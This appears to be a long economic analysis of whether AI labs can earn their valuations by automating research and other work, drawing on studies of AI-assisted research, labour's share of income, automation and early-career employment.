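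2. Better methods come from researchers' work and from computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and AI adds only to the work, then tripling the rate of improvement takes 3², or nine, times as much work.
3. Researchers make the easiest discoveries first, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more work as time goes on.

Cotra's rough estimate, which is very uncertain, is ten times as much research work. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve times. If she is right, most of the extra work is in a sense wasted, because there isn't enough computing power to test all the ideas it produces. In the second step, nine times the work brings three times the discoveries, so each unit of work is worth only a third as much as before. A researcher who directs nine times as much work is still worth three times as much, provided AI can't do the directing.

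Three differences may help explain how AI could double the pace of research at Anthropic but fail so badly on whole research projects elsewhere. The tests of whole projects used older models, the agents in them had nobody to tell them when an idea was hopeless, and the kind of work was different. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expect fast progress wherever AI can measure its own success, such as in making models run more efficiently, but doubt that this is enough to automate research as a whole. If AI did half of a project a hundred times faster and the other half took as long as before, the whole project would go only about twice as fast.

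AI may come to do that half too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd, based on extending the trend in Anthropic's figures. Todd expects Claude to lead the company's research by the middle of 2027 and perhaps to do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The trend covers only a few months, but METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks too, however. If Todd is right, the fourth premise will soon be false at the companies whose valuations are in dispute, but still true in hospitals and chemistry laboratories.

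### What has happened to scientists' jobs and pay

There is much less evidence on scientists' jobs than on their work. The experiments with research agents weren't designed to measure hiring or pay. Official employment figures appear months late and group scientists by field, not by how much of their work AI does. Palazzolo, in *How OpenAI Beat Math*, thinks mathematicians are probably feeling the same anxiety that software engineers have felt for months. But employment figures can't yet show the effect of OpenAI's October release, because American mathematics departments usually recruit in autumn and winter for jobs that start the following autumn. The first people they hire after the release will start work in 2027.

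The closest data on junior posts come from other occupations. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. Research may follow the same pattern, but a fall in junior research posts would be hard to attribute to AI, because many American universities cut or froze doctoral admissions in 2025 in response to federal cuts to research grants.

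A much-discussed 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers appeared to show that AI had large effects on materials scientists. His university, MIT, disavowed the paper in 2025 and said it had no confidence in the data, so the paper is not reliable evidence.

Pay for top AI researchers has risen sharply. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. These offers fit Cotra's calculation, in which people who can direct a great deal of AI work become more valuable, but very few people receive them, and they don't show what is happening to the pay of an ordinary biologist.

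Research budgets may determine what happens to everybody else. A company that sells more when its prices fall can pay for AI out of the extra sales. A university department usually has a fixed budget, which doesn't grow when it produces more research. Suppose a research institute spends $6 million of its $10 million budget on pay. If it starts spending $1 million a year on AI without extra funding, it must cut its spending on pay by a sixth or buy less equipment. It may produce far more research and still employ fewer people. Drug companies have more room to expand, because a new drug brings in revenue.

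Doctoral students are especially exposed. Their first research problem is often a modest one that a supervisor could solve but doesn't have time for. If a model can solve it for $200, the only reason left to give it to a student is training. If supervisors stopped assigning such problems, research would face the shortage that Gan predicts of people experienced enough to judge what AI produces.

### What research could pay the labs

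The world spends close to $3 trillion a year on research and development, according to the World Intellectual Property Organization, after adjusting for price differences between countries. No precise worldwide figure exists for the share spent on pay. If that share is 60 per cent, the research wage bill is $1.8 trillion, or about 3 per cent of what the world's workers earn.

Anthropic would need yearly revenue of about $1.3 trillion to justify its share price in early December, and the whole AI industry would need about $5 trillion. The table shows how much of that revenue could come from researchers' wages, depending on how much of their work AI replaces and what share of the savings AI labs can charge.

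| Research work that AI replaces | Wages saved | Labs' revenue at 20% of the saving | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | $450 billion | $90 billion | $225 billion |
| Half | $900 billion | $180 billion | $450 billion |
| All | $1.8 trillion | $360 billion | $900 billion |

Even if AI replaced every researcher in the world and AI companies kept half of the saving, they would earn less than a fifth of the $5 trillion the industry needs. At the more modest charge, they would earn 7 per cent of it. The assumption about researchers' pay hardly matters here, because total research spending, including laboratories and equipment, is $3 trillion, well short of what the industry needs.

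AI companies could earn a fair amount from research without replacing anyone. If AI saved every researcher in the world seven hours of a 40-hour week, that time would be worth about $300 billion a year. If AI companies received a fifth of that, they would earn $60 billion, a little less than Anthropic's current revenue from all its customers. That would be a good business for a software company, but justifying Anthropic's share price would require twenty times as much.

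Cheaper research might also lead companies to do more of it, but they would then have to pay for the extra testing as well. A drug company that can design molecules for almost nothing will still spend most of its money on trials.

### Does most of AI's value lie outside research?

Erdil and Barnett made a broader version of this argument at Epoch AI in 2025, in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, shortly before they helped to found Mechanize. They disagree with the many people in AI who expect its greatest effects to come from automated scientists, whose discoveries would transform the economy. They argue that research explains less of economic growth than people assume, because a lot of growth comes from using more machines, buildings and equipment. AI that did ordinary work throughout the economy would affect the other 97 per cent of wages.

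They also argue that research is a poor candidate for early automation. Scientists handle equipment, manage projects and work with other people as well as reasoning about abstract problems, so an AI that could do all of their work could probably do most other jobs too. The failures of research agents in 2026 support this, because the agents were good at the technical work but bad at managing a project. Mathematics partly contradicts it, because AI has become better than nearly everyone at proving theorems while still falling short of the standard Epoch expects of an ordinary employee.

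The usual reply is that research is worth far more than researchers are paid, because a discovery can make people more productive everywhere. Benjamin Jones, the economist who compared AI with farm machinery, estimated with Lawrence Summers in 2020 that the benefits of research to society are many times its cost. Suppose, for example, that research raises the world's productivity by 1 per cent a year and that AI doubles that rate. After ten years, output would be about 10 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. In an economy of $120 trillion, that is worth $12 trillion a year, four times what the world now spends on research.

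That may be a good reason for governments to pay for AI in science, but the labs' shareholders would gain less from it. If innovators kept 2.2 per cent of the benefit, as Nordhaus found they did in the past, they would receive about $260 billion a year. The labs would have to share that with the drug companies, chipmakers and others that turned the discoveries into products. A lab could try to keep more by developing its own drugs or materials, but it would have to pay for the factories and trials itself.

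A more important reply for valuations is that AI research makes AI better at everything else, so automating it could bring forward the profits from the other 97 per cent of wages. For an investor who wants a return of 10 per cent a year, cutting the wait from twenty years to ten would make those profits worth about two and a half times as much today, even if no customer ever bought AI to do research.

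The benefit to any one lab depends on what its rivals do. If Anthropic's research goes twice as fast and its rivals' doesn't, its lead will grow. If every lab's research goes twice as fast and the best downloadable models stay about three months behind, a lab will have no more time than before to charge for a new ability. But it may be able to charge more during that time, because three months of research will bring as much progress as six months did before.

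The largest estimates of this effect assume that the acceleration will feed on itself, as better AI does more research and produces better AI. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, warn that the debate over this assumption rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and recommend experiments to get better evidence. Such experiments could measure how much faster research goes when researchers have more AI help but no extra computing power. If the gain is small, the labs will have to keep buying more computing power to speed up their research, and more of the profit will go to the companies that supply it.

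## What happened to labour's share of income as tasks were automated

Researchers earn only about 3 per cent of the world's wages, so AI companies that want to earn trillions of dollars by replacing workers have to automate other jobs too. Earlier machines already took over many tasks in those jobs, nearly always with people still in the loop. In the United States, labour's share of income has fallen by about a sixth since 2000. Automation probably caused part of the fall, but economists disagree about how much, and most of the fall happened before ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

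### The American record

The main American series of labour's share covers businesses outside farming, which produce about three-quarters of the country's output. Workers received 53.0 per cent of these businesses' output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

The decline was uneven. Labour's share was 66.2 per cent in late 1960 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*) and averaged 62.4 per cent in the 1980s (Scheid, 2026). In early 2000, after computers had spread through American offices for two decades, it was 63.9 per cent, still above its 1980s average (Popular Information, *A new low for American workers*). Then it dropped quickly, and since 2010 it has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent. Well over half of the fall since 2000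 had happened by about 2010. Early 2000 was also the height of a technology boom, with low unemployment and large payouts from share options, so the fall looks steeper when measured from then.

Workers can earn more while their share of income shrinks, as happened in the latest year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), an index of the labour share, implies that the share was about 53.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. The table breaks down the change since then. The two price figures are derived from the others.

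| | Change over the year to the third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hourly pay, including benefits | +4.5% |
| Consumer prices | +3.5% |
| Hourly pay after inflation | +1.0% |
| Hours worked | +0.2% |
| Output per hour | +2.1% |
| Price of businesses' output | +4.1% |
| Labour share | −1.6% (from 53.9% to 53.0%) |

Workers put in slightly more hours and their hourly pay rose 1 per cent after inflation, so their total real pay was about 1.2 per cent higher than a year earlier. Labour's share of income still fell, because output per hour grew faster than real hourly pay and businesses raised their prices faster than consumer prices rose.

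Most of the year's fall came in the second quarter. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate, the price of businesses' output rose at an annual rate of 7.0 per cent that quarter, while labour costs per unit of output rose at only 1.3 per cent. Wages often take time to catch up with a burst of inflation, so part of the fall may reverse, and that part can be explained without automation. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) noted in August that workers had produced more all year without a proportional gain in real pay. Real hourly pay then rose in the third quarter.

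The Bureau also revises these figures after publication. It put the second-quarter share at 52.9 per cent in August and 52.8 per cent in September, and its November revision implies about 53.4 per cent. So 53.0 per cent could be a record low in November even though the Bureau had already published lower figures for the second quarter. The upward revision was about two-thirds the size of the fall over the whole year. The third-quarter figure is due for revision on 8 December.

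### What counts as workers' income

International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) gives a second measure. It reports that American employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income, which is all the income earned from production in the country. If the fourth quarter is similar, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which this share is below half.

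The two measures treat the self-employed differently. Take a shop owner who works 2,000 hours a year and makes $100,000, in an industry where employees earn $40 an hour. Some of her income pays for her work and some is a return on the money she put into the shop, but nobody records the split. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that she earns the same hourly pay as employees, so it counts $80,000 as labour income and the other $20,000 as capital income. The 49.6 per cent measure includes only employees' pay, so it counts none of her income as labour income.

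The Bureau's assumption can create a false trend. *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin, 2013) attributes about a third of the fall in the published share to the way the Bureau estimated self-employed people's pay. Tax law has a similar effect, because many American doctors, lawyers and consultants own their firms and can take their income as profit instead of salary. *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (Smith, Yagan and colleagues, 2022) estimates that changes in how such owners organise their businesses account for about a third of the fall in the corporate labour share since 1978.

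Some of the measured fall in labour's share comes from changes in accounting. American statisticians once treated a company's spending on software as an ordinary expense, like electricity. They now treat it as investment, which adds to measured output but not to pay, and in 2013 they did the same for research. Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020) argue in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* that these changes explain the whole long-run decline. The new method may well be better, since software lasts for years, but it lowers labour's share by counting income that statisticians used to leave out.

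AI could also lower the published labour share because its equipment wears out quickly. Suppose a country produces $100 of output, pays workers $55 and spends $15 replacing old equipment. Workers receive 55 per cent of total output and about 65 per cent of what is left after replacement. If replacement costs rise to $18 and pay falls to $53, workers' share of total output drops by two percentage points, but their share of what is left stays at about 65 per cent. Owners of capital are no better off relative to workers, because the money taken from pay is spent on replacing equipment such as chips.

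### Other rich countries

In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014), Karabarbounis and Neiman studied companies in 59 countries between 1975 and 2012 and found that labour's share of income fell by about five percentage points. They attributed roughly half of the decline to cheaper computers and other equipment, which encouraged companies to use machines instead of people.

Later work casts doubt on how global the decline was. Gutiérrez and Piton (2020), in *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-Housing) Labor Share*, pointed out that many countries' company statistics include housing and some self-employed people, while American statistics mostly don't. After making the figures comparable, they found that the labour share had still fallen in the United States but had stayed fairly stable in most other large rich economies.

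This suggests that automation alone doesn't explain the American decline. German and South Korean factories have far more robots per worker than American ones, and offices in other countries bought the same kinds of computers. Machines may have had different effects where unions were stronger or competition was tougher, but then those conditions are part of the explanation too.

### What automation did to workers' share

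Autor and Salomons (2018), in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, used data on 28 industries in 18 rich countries from 1970 to 2007 to find out whether jobs and income lost in one industry reappear in others. They had no direct measure of automation, so they used productivity growth in the same industry in other countries, to keep a local boom or strike from distorting the result.

When an industry became more productive, it employed fewer people and paid them a smaller share of its output. Other industries made up for the lost jobs, because cheaper products helped the industry's customers expand and because incomes in general rose, but they did not make up for the fall in labour's share. Autor and Salomons calculate that this effect accounts for a substantial part of the overall decline in labour's share, though not for its acceleration in the 2000s. Their estimates don't isolate the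 effect of automation, because productivity also grows for other reasons, such as better management.

Most of these industries still employed people at the end of the period, but they needed fewer. The sceptics' premise that AI doesn't replace workers as long as it needs a person in the loop would therefore have been wrong about these industries. It would have looked more accurate for the economy as a whole, where employment recovered.

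In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) tried to measure separately the tasks that workers lost to machines and the new tasks they gained. They took the change in each American industry's labour share and removed the part they could attribute to changes in wages and the cost of capital. They counted any remaining fall as displacement and any remaining rise as new tasks. The table gives the effect of each on labour demand, measured as the total wage bill per head of population.

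| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement, per year | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| New tasks, per year | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Net effect, per year | −0.01% | −0.35% |

In the first forty years, new tasks made up for nearly all the work lost to automation. In the next thirty, automation displaced workers faster and new tasks appeared more slowly, which reduced labour demand by about 10 per cent in total. Productivity growth still raised labour demand in both periods, but by less in the second.

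Acemoglu and Restrepo do not observe tasks directly, so anything else that lowers an industry's labour share can look like displacement. If American retailers had raised their prices and kept the extra money as profit, this method could have recorded the change as machines taking over shop work. They did find more displacement in industries that adopted more robots and other automation technology, which makes it more likely that they were measuring real displacement.

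Growth at firms that automate can hide losses at their competitors. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, followed 55,390 French manufacturers, of which 598 bought robots between 2010 and 2015. The buyers paid workers a smaller share of their output but hired more people because they grew, while their competitors shrank. Across whole industries, a 3.2 per cent fall in employment was associated with each rise of 20 percentage points in the share of workers employed by robot-using firms.

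Looking only at firms with robots would have given the impression that robots create jobs. Studies of firms that adopt AI have the same problem, because those firms may be growing at their rivals' expense.

Automation has affected pay very unevenly. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and place of birth. They estimated the share of each group's work that machines took over between 1980 and 2016, based on the routine jobs the group had held in industries that later automated. Groups that lost more tasks fell further behind in pay, and these task losses accounted for between 50 and 70 per cent of the changes in the American wage structure. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation lowered the real wages of men without a high-school diploma by 8.8 per cent, even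 though average wages rose. Some workers can therefore lose a lot even when labour's share of income changes little.

### Other explanations for the fall

News reports on the record low usually list several causes. Gulf Daily News mentions weaker unions, the movement of factory jobs to cheaper countries, automation and potentially AI. Academic economists add very large firms, weak competition and housing.

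The growth of large firms can lower the labour share even if no firm pays its workers a smaller share of its output. Suppose a town has two shops of equal size. One pays workers 70 per cent of its output and the other pays 40 per cent, so the town's labour share is 55 per cent. If the second shop grows until it has three-quarters of the business, the town's share falls to 47.5 per cent, although neither shop has changed how it divides its income. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, found that most of the fall in American census data from 1982 to 2012 came from business moving to firms that already had low labour shares. Kehrig and Vincent (2021), in *The Micro-Level Anatomy of the Labor Share Decline*, found that the overall labour share in manufacturing fell from 62 to 41 per cent between 1967 and 2012, while the typical factory's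 share rose slightly.

But automation may be the reason those firms grew. Hubmer and Restrepo, in *Not a Typical Firm*, point out that only a big company can spread the fixed cost of automating over enough sales. If big companies automate, cut their prices and take customers from other firms, the data will show superstar firms and an unchanged typical firm, even though automation started the process. This can't explain every industry, and they give automation a larger role in manufacturing than in retail.

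Companies with little competition can also raise prices without raising wages. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, estimate that American companies' prices rose from an average of 21 per cent above the cost of producing one more unit in 1980 to 61 per cent in 2016. Economists who count more of a company's overheads as part of that cost get much smaller increases. Barkai (2020), in *Declining Labor and Capital Shares*, found that what companies needed to pay for their buildings and machines had fallen as a share of output, as well as labour's share, while profits beyond the normal cost of capital had risen. If machines had simply replaced workers, spending on machines should have risen. But Barkai's result depends heavily on the return he assumes investors required.

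The timing of the fall fits trade as a cause fairly well, because China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and the American labour share fell fastest soon afterwards. Elsby and colleagues found that the labour share fell most in the industries most exposed to imports. They calculated that imports could account for 3.3 of the 3.9 percentage points that employees' share had lost over about 25 years. They treat this only as a leading possibility, because imports and automation often affected the same factories.

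Stansbury and Summers (2020), in *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis*, argue that workers lost the ability to bargain for part of their employers' profits as unions shrank, and that this could explain the entire fall in labour's share of income.

Rising house values, a rival explanation to automation, can't explain most of the fall in labour's share from 63.9 to 53.0 per cent, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves owner-occupied homes out of its series. Matthew Rognlie did show in 2015 that much of the measured rise in capital's share of income came from housing and from higher prices relative to costs, as Wossnig (2026) notes in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*.

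Economists have not agreed on how much of the fall each cause explains. Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, observe that the contributions claimed in different studies add up to several times the actual fall. Many of the studies compare industries or firms, which can show that a cause matters more in some places than others but not how much it changed the national total. Acemoglu and Restrepo's work on wages comes closest to testing the explanations directly against each other. When they included market power and the decline of unions alongside automation, automation still accounted for most of the change in relative wages. This result shows which workers gained or lost relative to others, but doesn't establish how the division of income between workers and owners changed.

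The cause of the fall in labour's share matters to investors in AI. If the share were still 63.9 per cent, American workers outside farming would receive about $2.7 trillion more a year at today's output, twice the revenue Anthropic needs to justify its share price. Much of this money went to large, profitable companies in ordinary industries, and only part of it to the makers of robots and software. If AI has the same effect, the labs' customers may gain the most.

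### AI and the labour share

Very few studies have measured AI's own effect on the labour share. *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions* (Minniti, Prettner and Venturini, 2025) used patents to measure each region's AI innovation since 2000. When a region's AI innovation doubled, its labour share fell by 0.5 to 1.6 per cent. The researchers estimate that AI may have reduced the average share, which was 52 per cent, by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points. High-skilled and medium-skilled workers lost most, mainly through lower pay.

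That effect is small and mostly reflects an earlier kind of AI. Patents also show where companies invent AI, which may not be where it is used. A region's labour share could fall because a successful AI developer there makes large profits, even if nobody in the region has lost work to a machine.

The same thing could be happening in the United States. Suppose chipmakers and other AI suppliers pay workers 10 per cent of their output, while the rest of the economy pays 55 per cent. If these suppliers grow from 1 to 3 per cent of the economy, the national labour share falls by 0.9 percentage points, as much as it fell in the past year. Scheid attributes the recent decline partly to companies' adoption of AI, but the national figures don't separate that effect from the effects of an investment boom or of inflation outpacing pay.

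*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) measured how far AI could do the tasks of workers in different American firms between 2010 and 2023. The results suggest that AI had little total effect on employment. Firms wanted fewer people in the occupations where AI could do most of the work, but firms that used AI also became more productive and hired more people overall. Workers did better when AI could do only a few of their tasks very well, because they could spend more time on the others. That supports the sceptics' view of partly automated jobs, although the data end before AI could carry out long projects by itself.

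People often treat forecasts based on what AI could do as if they were measurements. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, calculate that 93 per cent of the 236 occupations they examined will face at least a moderate risk by 2030 in the region that adopts AI fastest. They multiply scores for AI's abilities by an assumed speed of adoption, so the result can't test whether adoption replaces workers. They also note that such scores depend heavily on method. A famous study by Frey and Osborne put 47 per cent of American occupations at high risk from computers, but other researchers who looked at separate tasks instead of whole occupations got 9 to 14 per cent for rich countries.

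### Young workers in America

The strongest sign that AI is reducing employment comes from data on early-career workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and tracked employment in each age group, starting before ChatGPT's launch.

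A November 2025 update put the relative fall in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations at 16 per cent, up from 13 per cent in the first version that August. Older workers in the same occupations had no similar decline. The comparison is between workers at the same firm, so a bad year for technology companies can't alone explain the fall. Pay hardly changed, but employment fell, mainly in occupations where people used AI to do tasks for them rather than to learn or improve their own work.

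In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) used career records and job advertisements from about 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an AI adopter if it advertised for people to build AI into its operations. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, while senior employment did not. Adopters had mostly slowed their hiring of juniors rather than dismissing existing ones.

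Both studies are evidence against the premise that AI doesn't replace workers when people stay in the loop. Experienced employees still direct and check the AI, but their employers appear to need fewer beginners. Neither study can show how many jobs AI has eliminated across the country, though. A relative fall of 16 per cent could mean that one group shrank, the other grew, or both, and a young person who doesn't become a programmer may find another job. Companies also hired unusually large numbers of young programmers in 2021 and 2022, when interest rates were low, and may have cut back just as AI arrived. Comparing workers within the same firm only partly corrects for this.

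The effect on total pay is probably still tiny. If workers of this age in these occupations earned 1 per cent of the country's wages, losing 16 per cent of their jobs would lower the national wage bill by 0.16 per cent, less than the usual revision to the labour share.

### Almost no effect in Denmark

Danish data suggest the opposite. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and again in 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations that AI could plausibly change, including software development, accounting, teaching and journalism. They could link the answers to actual pay and hours because Denmark keeps detailed employment records for everyone.

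They compared how earnings and hours changed after ChatGPT's launch for people who used AI chatbots and people who didn't. They also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that didn't, since enthusiastic users might differ from their colleagues in other ways. They found no significant effect on pay or hours in any of the occupations, and their first estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent. A later version, which follows workers for two years after the launch, still rules out effects larger than 2 per cent.

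Chatbots saved users about 3 per cent of their working time on average, or roughly an hour a week. Workers received only 3 to 7 per cent of the value of that time as higher earnings. Some of the saved time went into new tasks that AI had created, such as teachers checking whether pupils had used ChatGPT for homework.

These results are compatible with the American ones. An average across workers of all ages could hide a fall among the youngest. The Danish surveys also asked about chatbots, which save an occasional hour, whereas newer AI agents can take over whole tasks. Comparing users with non-users would also miss any change that affected both equally. If AI made translation so cheap that every translator had to accept lower rates, translators who didn't use chatbots would lose as much as those who did, and the comparison would show no effect.

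The Danish study is better evidence against the premise that AI companies can make money only by replacing workers. People used chatbots widely, and many employers encouraged it, with no measurable cut in hours. But chatbots earned AI companies far less in 2024 than they do now. Anthropic's revenue has grown twelvefold in the past year, so most of the revenue whose source is in dispute did not exist when Humlum and Vestergaard ran their surveys.

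### Layoffs and AI revenue in 2026

Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs in the United States to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people US employers typically lay off or dismiss each month. Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026), although hiring had stalled.

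The count could be too high or too low. A company in trouble may prefer to say it is investing in AI, as critics suspect Block did when it cut its staff. Other companies may keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity. The count also leaves out jobs that employers never advertised, which seem to account for most of the effect on young workers.

Even so, the count helps to show where the labs' revenue comes from. If each of the 208,000 people cost an employer $100,000 a year, their combined pay was about $21 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI together had revenue at an annual rate of about $108 billion in the third quarter. Even if the labs had collected all of that pay, it would have covered less than a fifth of their revenue. If they had collected a more realistic 20 per cent, it would have covered only about 4 per cent. Some of the rest came from other countries and from slower hiring. But for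 the labs to get all their revenue from a 20 per cent share of saved wages, their customers would have had to save about $540 billion a year, equal to the pay of more than five million such workers. A saving that large would be hard to miss if most of it were in the United States. So most of the labs' revenue so far has probably come from customers who were buying extra output, or trying out AI in the hope of future savings.

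The labs may not be able to reach their targets in the same way. For the AI industry to earn the $5 trillion a year that Damodaran's prices imply entirely from saved wages, employers would have to cut their wage bills by an amount equal to 8 per cent of the world's present output if AI companies received half of the saving, or 21 per cent if they received a fifth. By comparison, the American labour share has fallen by 11 percentage points in 26 years, from all causes.

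Labour's share would fall by less than employers saved if displaced workers found other paid work, as most did in the industries that Autor and Salomons studied. How many could do so this time depends partly on how quickly the change happens. If AI lowered the labour share by only 0.1 percentage points this year, nobody could detect the effect among revisions to the data. But if the yearly effect doubled every year, the share would fall by 3.2 points in the sixth year and by 6.3 points over all six.
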